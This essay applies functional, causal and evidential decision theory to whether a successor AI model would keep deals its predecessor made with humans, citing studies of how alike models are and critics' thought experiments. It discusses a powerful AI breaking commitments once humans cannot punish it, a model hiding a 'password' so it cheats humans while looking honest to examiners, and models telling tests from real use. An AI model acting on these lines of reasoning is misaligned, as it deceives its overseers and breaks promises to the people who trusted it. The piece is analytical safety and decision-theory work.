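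To establish whether a successor runs the same decision procedure as its predecessor, somebody would have to compare the two models across many deals, including cases where each model believes it is powerful and safe from punishment. CoCo-Q was never in that position, so the company would need to keep CoCo-Q's weights and place it in simulations convincing enough to fool it. CoCo-R would also have to trust the results. If it found no match it could use, it would fall back on CDT and break the deal.

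The pragmatic version makes the successor's confidence in the dependence easier to interpret. The 22% that a small deal requires becomes the probability that a particular match holds, which experiments could raise or lower. But experiments can show only that two systems behave alike. They can't show that CoCo-R should treat its own choice as setting CoCo-Q's past behaviour. The pragmatic version's rule assumes this without argument, and a follower of CDT could accept every test result and still reject that assumption.

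### Graphs with decision rules

MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT without the phrase "same algorithm". In their mechanised causal graphs, every ordinary variable has a second node for the mechanism that sets its probabilities. The mechanism behind an agent's act is its decision rule, or policy. A forecast depends on the rule and not on the act, so the agent can see the forecast before acting without creating a circle. FDT then becomes

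value of rule *r* = expected utility given do(rule = *r*)

in a graph whose arrows can stand for logical as well as physical dependence.

Whether two agents run the same decision procedure also matters when drawing a causal graph of their choices. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agents have identical source code, so it is natural to draw an arrow from one agent's rule to the other's. In the natural graph for CoCo-Q and CoCo-R, the company's data and training methods are a common cause of both rules. If CoCo-R sets its own rule in that graph, CoCo-Q's rule does not change.

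Like Yudkowsky and Soares, MacDermott and colleagues have no method for finding the logical arrows by experiment. A follower of CDT, by contrast, could run an experiment by assigning acts at random to agents like itself, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen, and recording what happens. The paper also covers only problems with a single decision. A deal that outlives a model involves at least two decisions, made by different systems with different rules, so the graphs would have to be extended to represent it.

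The paper suggests replacing FDT with updateless EDT, which treats the agent's own rule as evidence about the world and so needs only statistical data. Under CoCo-R, the question would be how often AIs received such a benefit when the later model turned out to keep its deals. That is at least an empirical question, but answering it would require records that don't exist, covering many model generations that made deals and then kept or broke them when nobody could punish them.

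### How alike real models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Their measure corrects for this:

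similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. Chance agreement is what that probability would be for two unrelated models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Even if capable models are converging on one way of thinking, that may not strengthen the link between generations. The study compared equally capable models from different companies, while CoCo-Q and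 CoCo-R come from one company and differ enormously in capability.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest data set covers 349 models, gives an example closer to two generations of a model. A Llama 3.2 model and a related Llama 3.1 model gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. However, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so more than 99.8% of the time, so near-perfect agreement evidently doesn't require a known common ancestor.

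Other tests also found that different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In a narrower test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

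All of these questions have correct answers, but keeping a deal is a choice, and models agree much less about choices. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The models' competitive play was similar, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

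The best predictor of cooperation was the developer, so the AI version of the nationality predictor would do fairly well among models of the same period. It would do badly across generations, because cooperation fell 33-fold among OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold among Google's. If an older model cooperated half the time and its successor 33 times less often, the two could make the same choice at most about 52% of the time. In the earlier example, the models matched 70% of the time, and the humans' forecast had to be right 59% of the time even for a deal in which the successor gave up 3. The games have small stakes, but they are closer to a deal than exam questions are.

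### How models answer Newcomb-like questions

Researchers have also asked language models directly about decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits them with being the first to find that more capable models have more favourable attitudes towards EDT. Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

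This trend may not help humans who are owed something, because a CoCo-R that followed EDT would break the deal, like the hitchhiker who refuses to pay after reaching the city.

Kundu and colleagues measured how similar five models are on the Newcomb-like questions and on tests of moral judgement and personality. The scores for pairs of models ranged from 62% to 99%. Most of these scores are plain agreement rates, without the correction for chance that Goel and colleagues make.

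In the main experiment, nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Ten answers were collected for each setting. Six of the models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to reason that the other player was a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

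The six cooperative models look like followers of EDT or FDT, but many of these models seem to respond to being told they are similar, whether or not the similarity has anything to do with how they decide. In one test, the researchers gave five models similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which FDT would ignore. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified the scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

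After reading another model's answers and reasoning on a very hard exam, the models also rated it as much more similar to themselves than its answers justified. A successor that read CoCo-Q's records might make the same mistake and keep a deal as a result. Humans would be unwise to count on that, because a more capable successor is more likely to check where the similarity score came from.

### Why agreement is not yet dependence

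Kundu and colleagues model this behaviour with a number *b*, the likelihood that if one player changed strategy, the other would make the same change. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and a lone defector gets 3. If both players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting, she would get 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2*b*. Cooperating would give her 2, so she does better to cooperate whenever *b* is above one half.

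A measured agreement rate can be a poor estimate of *b*, because two models can make the same choice for different reasons and differ only when they get a new input. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, all the models except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time, so Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini agreed almost perfectly. But when the researchers told both models that they were 100% similar to the other player, Gemini cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini still defected. For CoCo-Q and CoCo-R, the new input is power, and it arrives after the humans have made their offer.

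Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their model requires some sympathy with EDT, since a follower of CDT who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever *b* is. FDT is also stricter than their model. If two AI models learned the same false claim from the same web page, the page is a common cause of their agreement, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. An AI model that imagines giving a different answer has no reason to imagine that the page or the other model's answer was different.

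Examining the models' internals would provide better evidence. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that systems with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so shared mistakes can serve as a proxy for shared mechanisms. Interpretability researchers might one day check the mechanisms directly and find that CoCo-Q and CoCo-R use the same internal process to decide about deals, and that this process ignores who can punish whom. That would remove most of the worry about different inputs. A critic could still say that the two models only have similar processes, because changing the process in one would leave the other unchanged.

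The humans can avoid much of this difficulty if they forecast CoCo-R's behavior by running CoCo-R itself before they hand over part of the benefit. The same weights with the same input compute the same function on any ordinary reading, so nobody has to decide how alike two generations are. But CoCo-R must be unable to tell the test input from the real one, and during the test it must believe, as it would in the real situation, that nobody is in a position to punish it.

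## Cases in which functional decision theory accepts a known loss

Suppose the humans do run CoCo-R itself, in a test that it can't tell from the real situation, and grant the benefit because it keeps the deal there. Their offer then depends on its function about as firmly as possible. CoCo-R goes into service, the benefit arrives, and the payment falls due. CoCo-R knows that it will end up with 7 if it keeps the deal and 10 if it breaks the deal, but FDT still recommends keeping it.

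Critics have constructed several cases in which a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) takes the worse of two options while knowing the outcome of each. They think such advice refutes the theory.

### A full box and a full wallet

The mildest case is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In Schwarz's version, a demon who is very good at predicting people puts $1,000 in the left box. The demon puts $1,000,000 in the right box if it predicts that the participant will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the right box empty. The participant can see into both boxes. If she sees the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, because together they hold $1,001,000. FDT recommends taking only the right box, because if her decision function had output "both", the demon would probably have foreseen it and left that box empty. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the participant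 can see that the box is full.

A successor that already holds the benefit is in this participant's position, with three differences. The participant gives up about a thousandth of the money in front of her, whereas CoCo-R gives up three tenths. The demon studied the participant herself, while humans who make their offer early can't study CoCo-R. Nobody is waiting for the participant's $1,000, but humans are waiting for what CoCo-R would give up.

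A commenter on Schwarz's blog proposed a case that looks more like a deal, and Schwarz restated it. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had just read the FDT paper and worked out that the theory would tell him to return the $9. This amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 with $10 and returns the $9, although he already has the $20 in his wallet and Alice can't make him give any of it back.

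Alice hadn't promised or asked for anything on Monday. She needn't even have known that Fred follows FDT, because she only worked out what the theory recommends. FDT therefore appears to leave Fred open to anyone with a convincing enough story. He has some protection, because returning the money gains him $1 if the story is true but loses him $9 if Alice would have paid him $20 anyway. He should therefore return it only if he is more than 90% sure of the story. An FDT successor should be just as suspicious of people who ask for payment based on a forecast they say they made. Humans who hope to be paid would do well to record, before making the offer, both their forecast and what they would have done if it had been unfavourable.

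### Blackmail

In Schwarz's Blackmail, someone can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep secret something they did that would ruin them if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. According to Schwarz, FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed in the first place. He objects that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

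A commenter objected in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. This is correct. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure is as bad as losing $100,000, and she approaches only people she expects to pay. Someone disposed to pay loses $1 almost every time, while someone disposed to refuse loses $100,000 whenever she misjudges them. Refusing is the better policy only if she errs less than about once in 100,000 cases, or about once in 100 if she demands $1,000. Schwarz replied, also correctly, that a blackmailer can be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay $1.

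Functional decision theory gives a successor a reason to keep deals, because humans withhold the benefit of a deal from an AI they expect to break it. By the same calculation, the successor has a reason to resist threats, because a blackmailer leaves alone the people she expects to refuse. Humans who add a threat to a deal may therefore get less from it.

Sometimes it's unclear which of the two an arrangement is. Suppose humans withheld the right to own property from AI systems only because they expected an AI to pay for it. CoCo-R could then reason like the blackmail victim, since an AI that was sure not to pay would have received the right for free.

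### Bomb

MacAskill holds that any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When a decision-maker is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act will bring, she should choose the act that brings the most. FDT violates this principle in his Bomb case.

You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, your life is happy, and nobody will ever predict you again.

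CDT and EDT recommend taking Right, which costs $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your function had output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. A person disposed to take Right always loses $100, while a person disposed to take Left loses nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. MacAskill finds FDT's recommendation much less plausible than even the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives. He answers the objection that nobody is ever fully certain of anything by arguing that a person is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

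Under Guaranteed Payoffs, a CoCo-R that already holds the benefit should break the deal. But, as several commenters on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* point out, the same principle forbids the hitchhiker from paying the driver, and anyone known to follow it would have trouble making a credible promise. People who think the hitchhiker should pay have rejected the principle, so MacAskill can't assume it when arguing with them. He can still appeal to the judgement, which many people share, that taking Left is absurd.

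The stakes may partly explain that judgement. One commenter compares Bomb to a button that pays $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. Most people wouldn't press it, though they take far larger risks for less. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT then recommends Left if the predictor errs less than 10% of the time, which is much easier to accept.

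Bomb is also a poor match for CoCo-R's situation. Someone who would take Left sees a bomb only after an extremely rare prediction error, whereas a successor that would keep the deal has the benefit nine times out of ten when the humans' forecasts are 90% accurate. The counterpart of Bomb would be a successor that receives nothing because the humans misjudge it, but keeps its side of the deal anyway. In the worked example, such a successor owes nothing. Humans have good reason to write their deals this way, because they then never need a successor to make the kind of sacrifice that Bomb describes.

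In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog criticized FDT again, using a case whose timing is closer to that of a deal. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you, and wakes you only if he predicts that thirty years later you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Thirty years after you wake up, FDT recommends cutting off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because you are already awake and nothing you do now can make it more likely that you were woken.

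CoCo-R could say the same about a benefit that AI systems received years before anyone trained it. But if you had to pay the person who woke you instead of cutting off a leg, you would face the hitchhiker's problem with a thirty-year delay, and paying would no longer seem crazy. Bomb and the leg case are shocking partly because the sacrifice helps nobody, whereas CoCo-R's payment goes to the humans who granted the benefit. A critic could answer that this only adds a moral reason to pay, and that FDT is supposed to work for an agent with no such reasons. That seems right, and it makes a purely self-interested CoCo-R more like the person in the leg case than like a hitchhiker who pays out of gratitude.

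### What the simulated chooser sees

MacAskill's description of Bomb omits something important. The predictor ran a simulation of you, but did the simulated chooser see a bomb?

Commenters on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* discuss both answers at length. Suppose the simulated agent saw no bomb. Anyone would then take Left, so the predictor should have predicted Left. If you now see a bomb, she has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion, and she wasn't trying to predict what you would choose on seeing it. UDT then recommends Right, which is also the common-sense choice, so Bomb is not a counterexample.

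Suppose instead that the simulation saw a bomb and the same note. Then you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking Left will save the real person $100 and hurt nobody. But this is a reason to take Left only if you care about the real person. Someone who cares only about "me, whichever one I am" will reason that if they are the simulation, they will end as soon as they choose, so the choice doesn't matter to them, and if they are real, they should avoid the bomb. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking any individual as "me". Another commenter notes that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. But if they didn't commit, it's hard to say why they should act as though they had.

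Bentham's Bulldog rejects the appeal to simulations altogether. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and then anyone who is conscious knows that they aren't in it. Also, a self-interested chooser who is the simulation has no reason to care about the real person.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where FDT has many supporters, repairs the case differently. In this version the boxes are transparent, and the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. If you take Left, you avoid paying $100 but set off a glitter bomb and spend hours cleaning your living room. FDT still recommends Left, and because the post doesn't specify that the predictor used a simulation, you can no longer avoid the problem by supposing that you are one.

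If humans test a successor such as CoCo-R by pretending to give it a benefit, then whenever it has a benefit and owes a payment, it may be in a test. It can't rule this out by noticing that it is conscious, because the tested copy and the deployed copy are the same kind of program.

CoCo-R might then keep the deal without using FDT. Let *t* be its credence that it is in the test, and suppose that it cares about the world and not about which copy it is. If it is in the test, keeping the deal leads the humans to grant a benefit worth at least 7, even after payment. If it isn't, keeping it means a loss of 3. A follower of CDT keeps the deal if 7*t* is greater than 3(1 − *t*), that is, if *t* is above 0.3. With one test for each real occasion, *t* would be about 0.5.

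This fails if CoCo-R can recognise the test, if it cares only about itself, or if the humans forecast its behaviour without running it. One commenter, who defends FDT on most points, says that if the predictor doesn't simulate you and you know she predicted Right, you should take Right. The commenter compares this to waking up midway through the hitchhiker's journey, after the driver has already decided to save you. That fairly describes a model trained after the humans have made their offer, and here a defender of FDT seems to favour not paying.

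### Procreation

In Procreation, Schwarz replaces the predictor with a parent. A woman is deciding whether to have children. She knows they would make her miserable, but she would much rather exist miserably than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably have had none, and she wouldn't exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and she is miserable. If she followed CDT, she would have no children, because she already exists whatever she chooses, and she would be happy.

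Suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 2 and never existing 0, and that father and daughter make the same choice 90% of the time. Under FDT, the value to the daughter of having children is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the value of not having them is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Under CDT, her existence is already settled, so having children is worth 2 and not having them is worth 10.

Procreation is the critics' case closest to the argument that links CoCo-R to its predecessor. In both, a later agent reasons about an earlier one that chose by the same theory, and the earlier agent's choice determined whether the later one would have something it values. Neither involves mind reading or simulations. CoCo-R may even exist because CoCo-Q was honest, if the company would have stopped training new models after catching CoCo-Q cheating.

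Two commenters on Schwarz's post argue that the case is impossible. One says that if having children made the father miserable, he can only have done it for the sake of his own existence, and so did his own father, back to an ancestor who had no such reason. The other points out that the scenario gives the daughter a reason to have children but gives her father no matching one. Schwarz replies that the daughter only needs reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can both analyse the case without running into a paradox.

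His reply works for the daughter, who may reasonably be mistaken about her father, but it works less well for an AI with records. CoCo-R can find out that CoCo-Q was the first model to make a deal and inherited no debt, so the two models did not face the same choice.

A successor's choice resembles its predecessor's more closely with each generation that keeps the deal. If CoCo-R keeps the deal and humans let the next model hold the same benefit as a result, that model will have a predecessor that faced nearly the same choice. This similarity therefore gives the first successor to inherit an obligation the weakest reason to honor it, and all the later deals depend on whether it does.

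Another commenter objected in 2022 that Procreation gives the two theories different problems. A daughter who follows CDT has a father who follows FDT, so she can be happy, while a daughter who follows FDT can only choose between misery and not existing. The objection is fair. If every father instead shares his daughter's theory, most CDT followers are never born, and FDT followers live miserably.

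But Schwarz's original version is the worrying one for deals. In it, the person who does best follows CDT but had a father who followed FDT. The corresponding AI successor inherits the benefit of a deal from an honest predecessor, doesn't share that predecessor's decision theory, and keeps everything instead of honoring the deal. Since the company trains the two models separately, it may well produce such a pair.

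### Which agents get more

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to cases like these by arguing that followers of FDT get more of what they want out of life. They add that it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from your daughter for fear that she would adopt the correct theory and do worse.

MacAskill objects that "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" measures success in several ways without choosing one. Sometimes success means what an agent gets over its life, sometimes its average payoff if it faced one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes what it would get in possible worlds other than the actual one. Schwarz makes a similar complaint. Someone who is already being blackmailed, or already sees the full box, does better with causal decision theory. The advantage of functional decision theory appears only if we also count how often each kind of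 agent gets into such situations.

The table shows how much this matters in the successor's case. It uses the earlier figures, with a benefit of 10, a payment of 3, and humans who forecast correctly 90% of the time.

| What is measured | Successor that keeps the deal | Successor that breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases, counted from before the offer | 6.3 | 1 |
| Average among successors that hold the benefit | 7 | 10 |
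| Average if humans grant the benefit whatever they forecast | 7 | 10 |

Of 100 keepers, 90 hold the benefit and the group ends up with a total of 630, while only 10 of 100 breakers hold it and their total is 100. Each breaker that holds the benefit does better than any keeper, but breakers do worse as a group because so few of them hold it. Neither side disputes this arithmetic.

The last row shows that the environment matters too, and the critics give more extreme examples. Schwarz imagines somebody who punishes agents that follow FDT, so an engineer would be wise not to build such an agent. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

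Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. But Schwarz points out that the theories disagree about what "depends" means. A follower of CDT will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect.

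Demski, however, thinks that FDT has an advantage over CDT and EDT. If a follower of CDT or EDT could choose a decision procedure for problems it will face later, it would often switch to FDT, whereas a follower of FDT would keep FDT. The advantage is real, but CoCo-R probably couldn't benefit from it. A follower of CDT would value the switch only for its effect on forecasts that people make afterward, and the humans forecast CoCo-R's behaviour before CoCo-R existed.

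Schwarz plays down the need for a new theory by saying that Newcomb-like situations almost never occur in a world like ours. In 2022, a commenter challenged this with the example of an aircraft that has three identical autopilots and obeys the majority. Each autopilot can prove that the other two will agree and outvote it, so under CDT, turning left and turning right have the same value unless the others have failed. Schwarz accepted that there is some pull towards pretending that one's own output controls the others, as EDT in effect does and CDT does not. He thought a variant with three human pilots would be a Newcomb-type problem that is fairly easy to set up. The commenter believes that autopilots using FDT would crash the plane, because they would also consider different past commands, which would contradict the instruments. Schwarz thought this plausible but wanted a simpler example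 to confirm it.

The autopilots are copies that receive the same data at the same moment, so they are much more alike than two generations of a model. They still show that correlated choices can matter for ordinary machines, not only in stories about demons.

### The odds before the choice

Demski makes the claim that FDT gets more utility precise by using UDT's standard, which is a policy's expected value under the prior that defines the problem. Taking Left in Bomb is correct by that standard. Objecting that the bomb is plainly there is like taking a bet at a trillion trillion to one in your favour, losing, and then calling the bet foolish. Another commenter, who works at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, compares the critics to people who call airline passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

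The same commenter offers a less extreme case. A good predictor proposes a coin toss that pays you $2 if you win and costs you $1 if you lose. Nobody can enforce payment, and she pays winners only if she predicts that they would have paid after losing. If you lose, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should keep your dollar. But people who do that never collect when they win, while people who pay make 50 cents per toss on average. Few would call paying insane here, although it is also a known loss.

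MacAskill doubts that a prior is the right standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thinks Demski's standard would absurdly have you choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy according to the prior is "take whichever you turn out to like", so the agent does use what it has learned. CoCo-R could likewise respond to news, such as by refusing to keep its side of the deal if it found that the humans had faked theirs. But it must not treat the arrival of the benefit as a reason to ignore the cases where the benefit never came.

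Demski also demands that every decision problem come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the "construction". In Bomb, the construction is the predictor's routine, which makes a bomb extremely unlikely for anyone who would take Left. MacAskill's description starts after the routine has finished, and Demski thinks we can insist on starting earlier. He notes that this doesn't require logical counterfactuals, because one can draw the problem as a game tree with a single player. FDT's advice is then the best strategy for the whole tree, while CDT also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onwards.

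This is a good demand, but it doesn't clearly favour the humans. One construction of CoCo-R's problem starts with humans who forecast its behaviour and then decide whether to make an offer. Another starts with a company that trains a model in a world where AI systems already own property. In the second, every successor holds the benefit whatever its disposition, so breaking the deal is best even by Demski's standard. Both constructions describe the same events, and Demski's rule requires a construction but doesn't say how far back it should begin. Whoever draws the tree must also link the humans' forecast to CoCo-R's choice, which is the dependence that premise 2 assumes.

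Some defenders of FDT deny that the agent is in the situation. An early commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the cases where CDT does better are logically impossible, because a perfect blackmailer never approaches someone who follows FDT. Schwarz answered that his predictors were fallible, so the cases can occur. A later commenter passed on a reply from LessWrong that the person being blackmailed may be real or hypothetical, and that the decision to pay or refuse settles which. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. A successor with property in its name would presumably be just as sure that it is real.

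Another defender compares thought experiments to software tests and claims that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replies that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He prefers to judge theories by their results in a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about, but admits he can't prove that this is the right test.

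Neither side has an argument from neutral premises that would persuade the other. But Demski's reply seems to show that keeping the deal isn't a simple mistake, since keeping it follows from a coherent standard. The reply doesn't show that a successor that already has the benefit has any reason to adopt that standard.

### Whether keeping the deal would be rational, and whether it would happen

All these cases concern what an agent ought to do. A counterexample to FDT is evidence that keeping the deal would be irrational for a CoCo-R that cares only about its own goals, but it doesn't show what CoCo-R will do. A successful defence of FDT wouldn't make CoCo-R follow it either. People choose one box or both in Newcomb's problem without having a decision theory, and an AI might keep deals for reasons that a decision theorist would consider bad.

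Bentham's Bulldog, a critic of the theory, says that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. MacAskill, another critic, thinks that what to code into an AI has a much messier answer than any of the standard theories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* suggests that supporters stop calling their advice rational and present it as loyalty to past commitments. One commenter objected that the meaning of "rational" is too important to give up just to sound less absurd. According to the post, an agent would make the same choices under either description, so this part of the dispute matters little to humans who are waiting for a payment.

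The two questions are still connected, because a very capable AI might examine its own reasoning and drop whatever it finds mistaken. If the critics are right, such an AI could stop following FDT just when it has become strong enough to break its deals. CoCo-R's training data may also have included discussions of Bomb, and it could find the objection as persuasive as many philosophers do. How likely this is depends on how a model's training and later reflection affect its choices, which thought experiments like Bomb can't show.

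A developer could agree with MacAskill about Bomb and still prefer to build a successor that takes Left, because humans can make deals with it. But a company whose training has already gone wrong can't assume it chose how CoCo-R reasons.

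## Why a successor that accepts the theory might still break the deal

Even if the critics are wrong about FDT and training happened to produce a CoCo-R that follows it, CoCo-R could break the deal without misapplying the theory. FDT gives it a reason to keep the deal only if the humans' offer depended on its choice, it wants what the offer brought, and it reasons from a point where the offer was still open.

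### A box that is full either way

Agents that follow FDT aren't necessarily friendly to everyone who deals with them in good faith. People sometimes assume they are, because these agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with their copies. Defenders of the theory answer with a parable in which Omicron, the little sister of Newcomb's predictor, puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another. She tells an agent that follows FDT that it may take either box or both, and that she decided beforehand whether to fill the first one. The agent takes both, because Omicron didn't base her decision on a prediction and the million would have been there whatever the agent was going to do.

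The same agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, unless cooperating with the rock wins it enough cooperation from others. Suppose that 10% of the opponents it expects to meet are such rocks, and that the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would also cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with everybody is worth 2 on average and defecting against the rocks is worth 1.2, so the agent cooperates with the rocks. A successor might likewise pay humans who would have made the offer regardless, if most of the parties it expects to deal with care about how it treats such humans. FDT's defenders doubt that it would expect this. With half the reachable universe at stake, those other parties would also have to offer an enormous amount to make paying worthwhile.

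So the humans' offer has to vary with CoCo-R's output, and one can work out by how much. Let *k* be the chance that they grant the benefit if its function outputs "keep", and *d* the chance if it outputs "break":

value of keeping = *k* × (B − C)

value of breaking = *d* × B

Keeping the deal is better when *k*/*d* is greater than B/(B − C). With a benefit of 10 and a payment of 3, humans must be at least 1.43 times as likely to make the offer to a keeper as to a breaker. This threshold rises to 2 times for a payment of 5 and 10 times for a payment of 9.

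A sensible-looking decision can fail this test completely. A lab that only half understands its new model might guess that there is a 50% chance the model will hand over half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than the lab expects from a reckless rival's AI, so it releases the model. But it would have reasoned the same way about any model that looked like this one, so *k* and *d* are both 1, and a model that breaks the deal ends up with twice as much as one that keeps it.

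### Promises from a younger AI

On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to promises, arguing that a superintelligence would lack both reasons people have for keeping their word. One is honour. They think humans dislike cheating because a good reputation was useful to our ancestors, and a general distaste for cheating was easier for evolution to produce than one limited to cases where reputation mattered. They doubt that training would produce the same shortcut. Human honour also tends to fail when one side becomes much stronger, as when European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

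A superintelligence would also lack the practical reason to keep a deal, since nobody could punish it for breaking one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might be able to bind itself. But humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake by a young AI that doesn't know how it will think later. If the AI offered them tools for checking, they couldn't be sure that the tools worked. The grown AI could later conclude that these humans would have released almost any AI.

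They concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people and this way of talking still has a lot of control over what the AIs do. But they expect it to lose that control in a superintelligence, and suggest thinking of the weaker AI as a different person from the stronger one. This is a figure of speech when a single AI matures, but CoCo-R really is a different model from CoCo-Q, so even a sincere promise from CoCo-Q is weak evidence of what CoCo-R will do.

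No experiment supports the prediction. The part about honour depends on what training instils, which is open to dispute. The practical part assumes only that humans can't see how a future model will decide, which is hard to deny when the model hasn't been built yet.

### What the humans would have to foresee

FDT recommends paying only the people who could tell successors that would keep the deal from those that would break it. So even if the humans established that CoCo-R will follow FDT, they would still have to foresee whether it will judge that they could tell. That judgment depends on how good the humans' foresight is.

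Computer programs can sometimes escape this circle. FairBot, a program from research at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. But each has to read the other's code, and in 2028 CoCo-R has no code to read. A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with opponents that provably cooperate with it, but it defects against certain "suckers", and humans who grant a benefit to whichever model comes next closely resemble them.

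Understanding most of CoCo-R would not be enough either. Suppose some obscure part of the model contains a password, and it deals honestly only with parties that can find it. Humans who examine the model see a fairly ordinary follower of FDT, with a few parts they don't understand. A much more capable trading partner finds the password and is treated honestly. The model can then cheat humans and still trade with anyone who understands it fully. Although an honest model has a reason to make itself easy to read, a dishonest one has an even stronger reason to seem that way.

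Some of FDT's defenders conclude that bargaining is pointless. They argue that anyone who could verify that an AI will keep a complicated bargain, and that the bargain is good for humans, could use the same understanding to build an AI that does good things without a bargain. This argument is persuasive when the payment is half the universe and somebody has to specify what the AI should do with it. It seems too strong when the payment is a small, fixed sum. A company might be able to check whether a finished model would transfer it, even if the company didn't know how to give the model good values.

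### Replies from people who expect some trade

One reply is that the argument applies mostly to large shares. Some people who accept it when the share is half the universe still think that a misaligned AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. The formula partly supports this view. If the payment is a millionth of the benefit, *k* has to exceed *d* by only about one part in a million, and it would be surprising if the humans' examination made no difference at all.

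FDT's defenders answer that a superintelligence could check. A single star system is roughly a 10⁻²⁴ share of the reachable universe. To be confident enough to refuse even that, the successor needs about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, and an AI with a star's worth of resources might find it by studying human brains and records. It doesn't help the humans that examiners generally prefer well-behaved models, since the successor asks whether they would have spotted this particular breach. If the records show that they never looked in the right place, the successor can be nearly certain that they would have missed it. Good records of an examination can therefore help CoCo-R justify refusing as easily as they can help the humans claim what they were promised.

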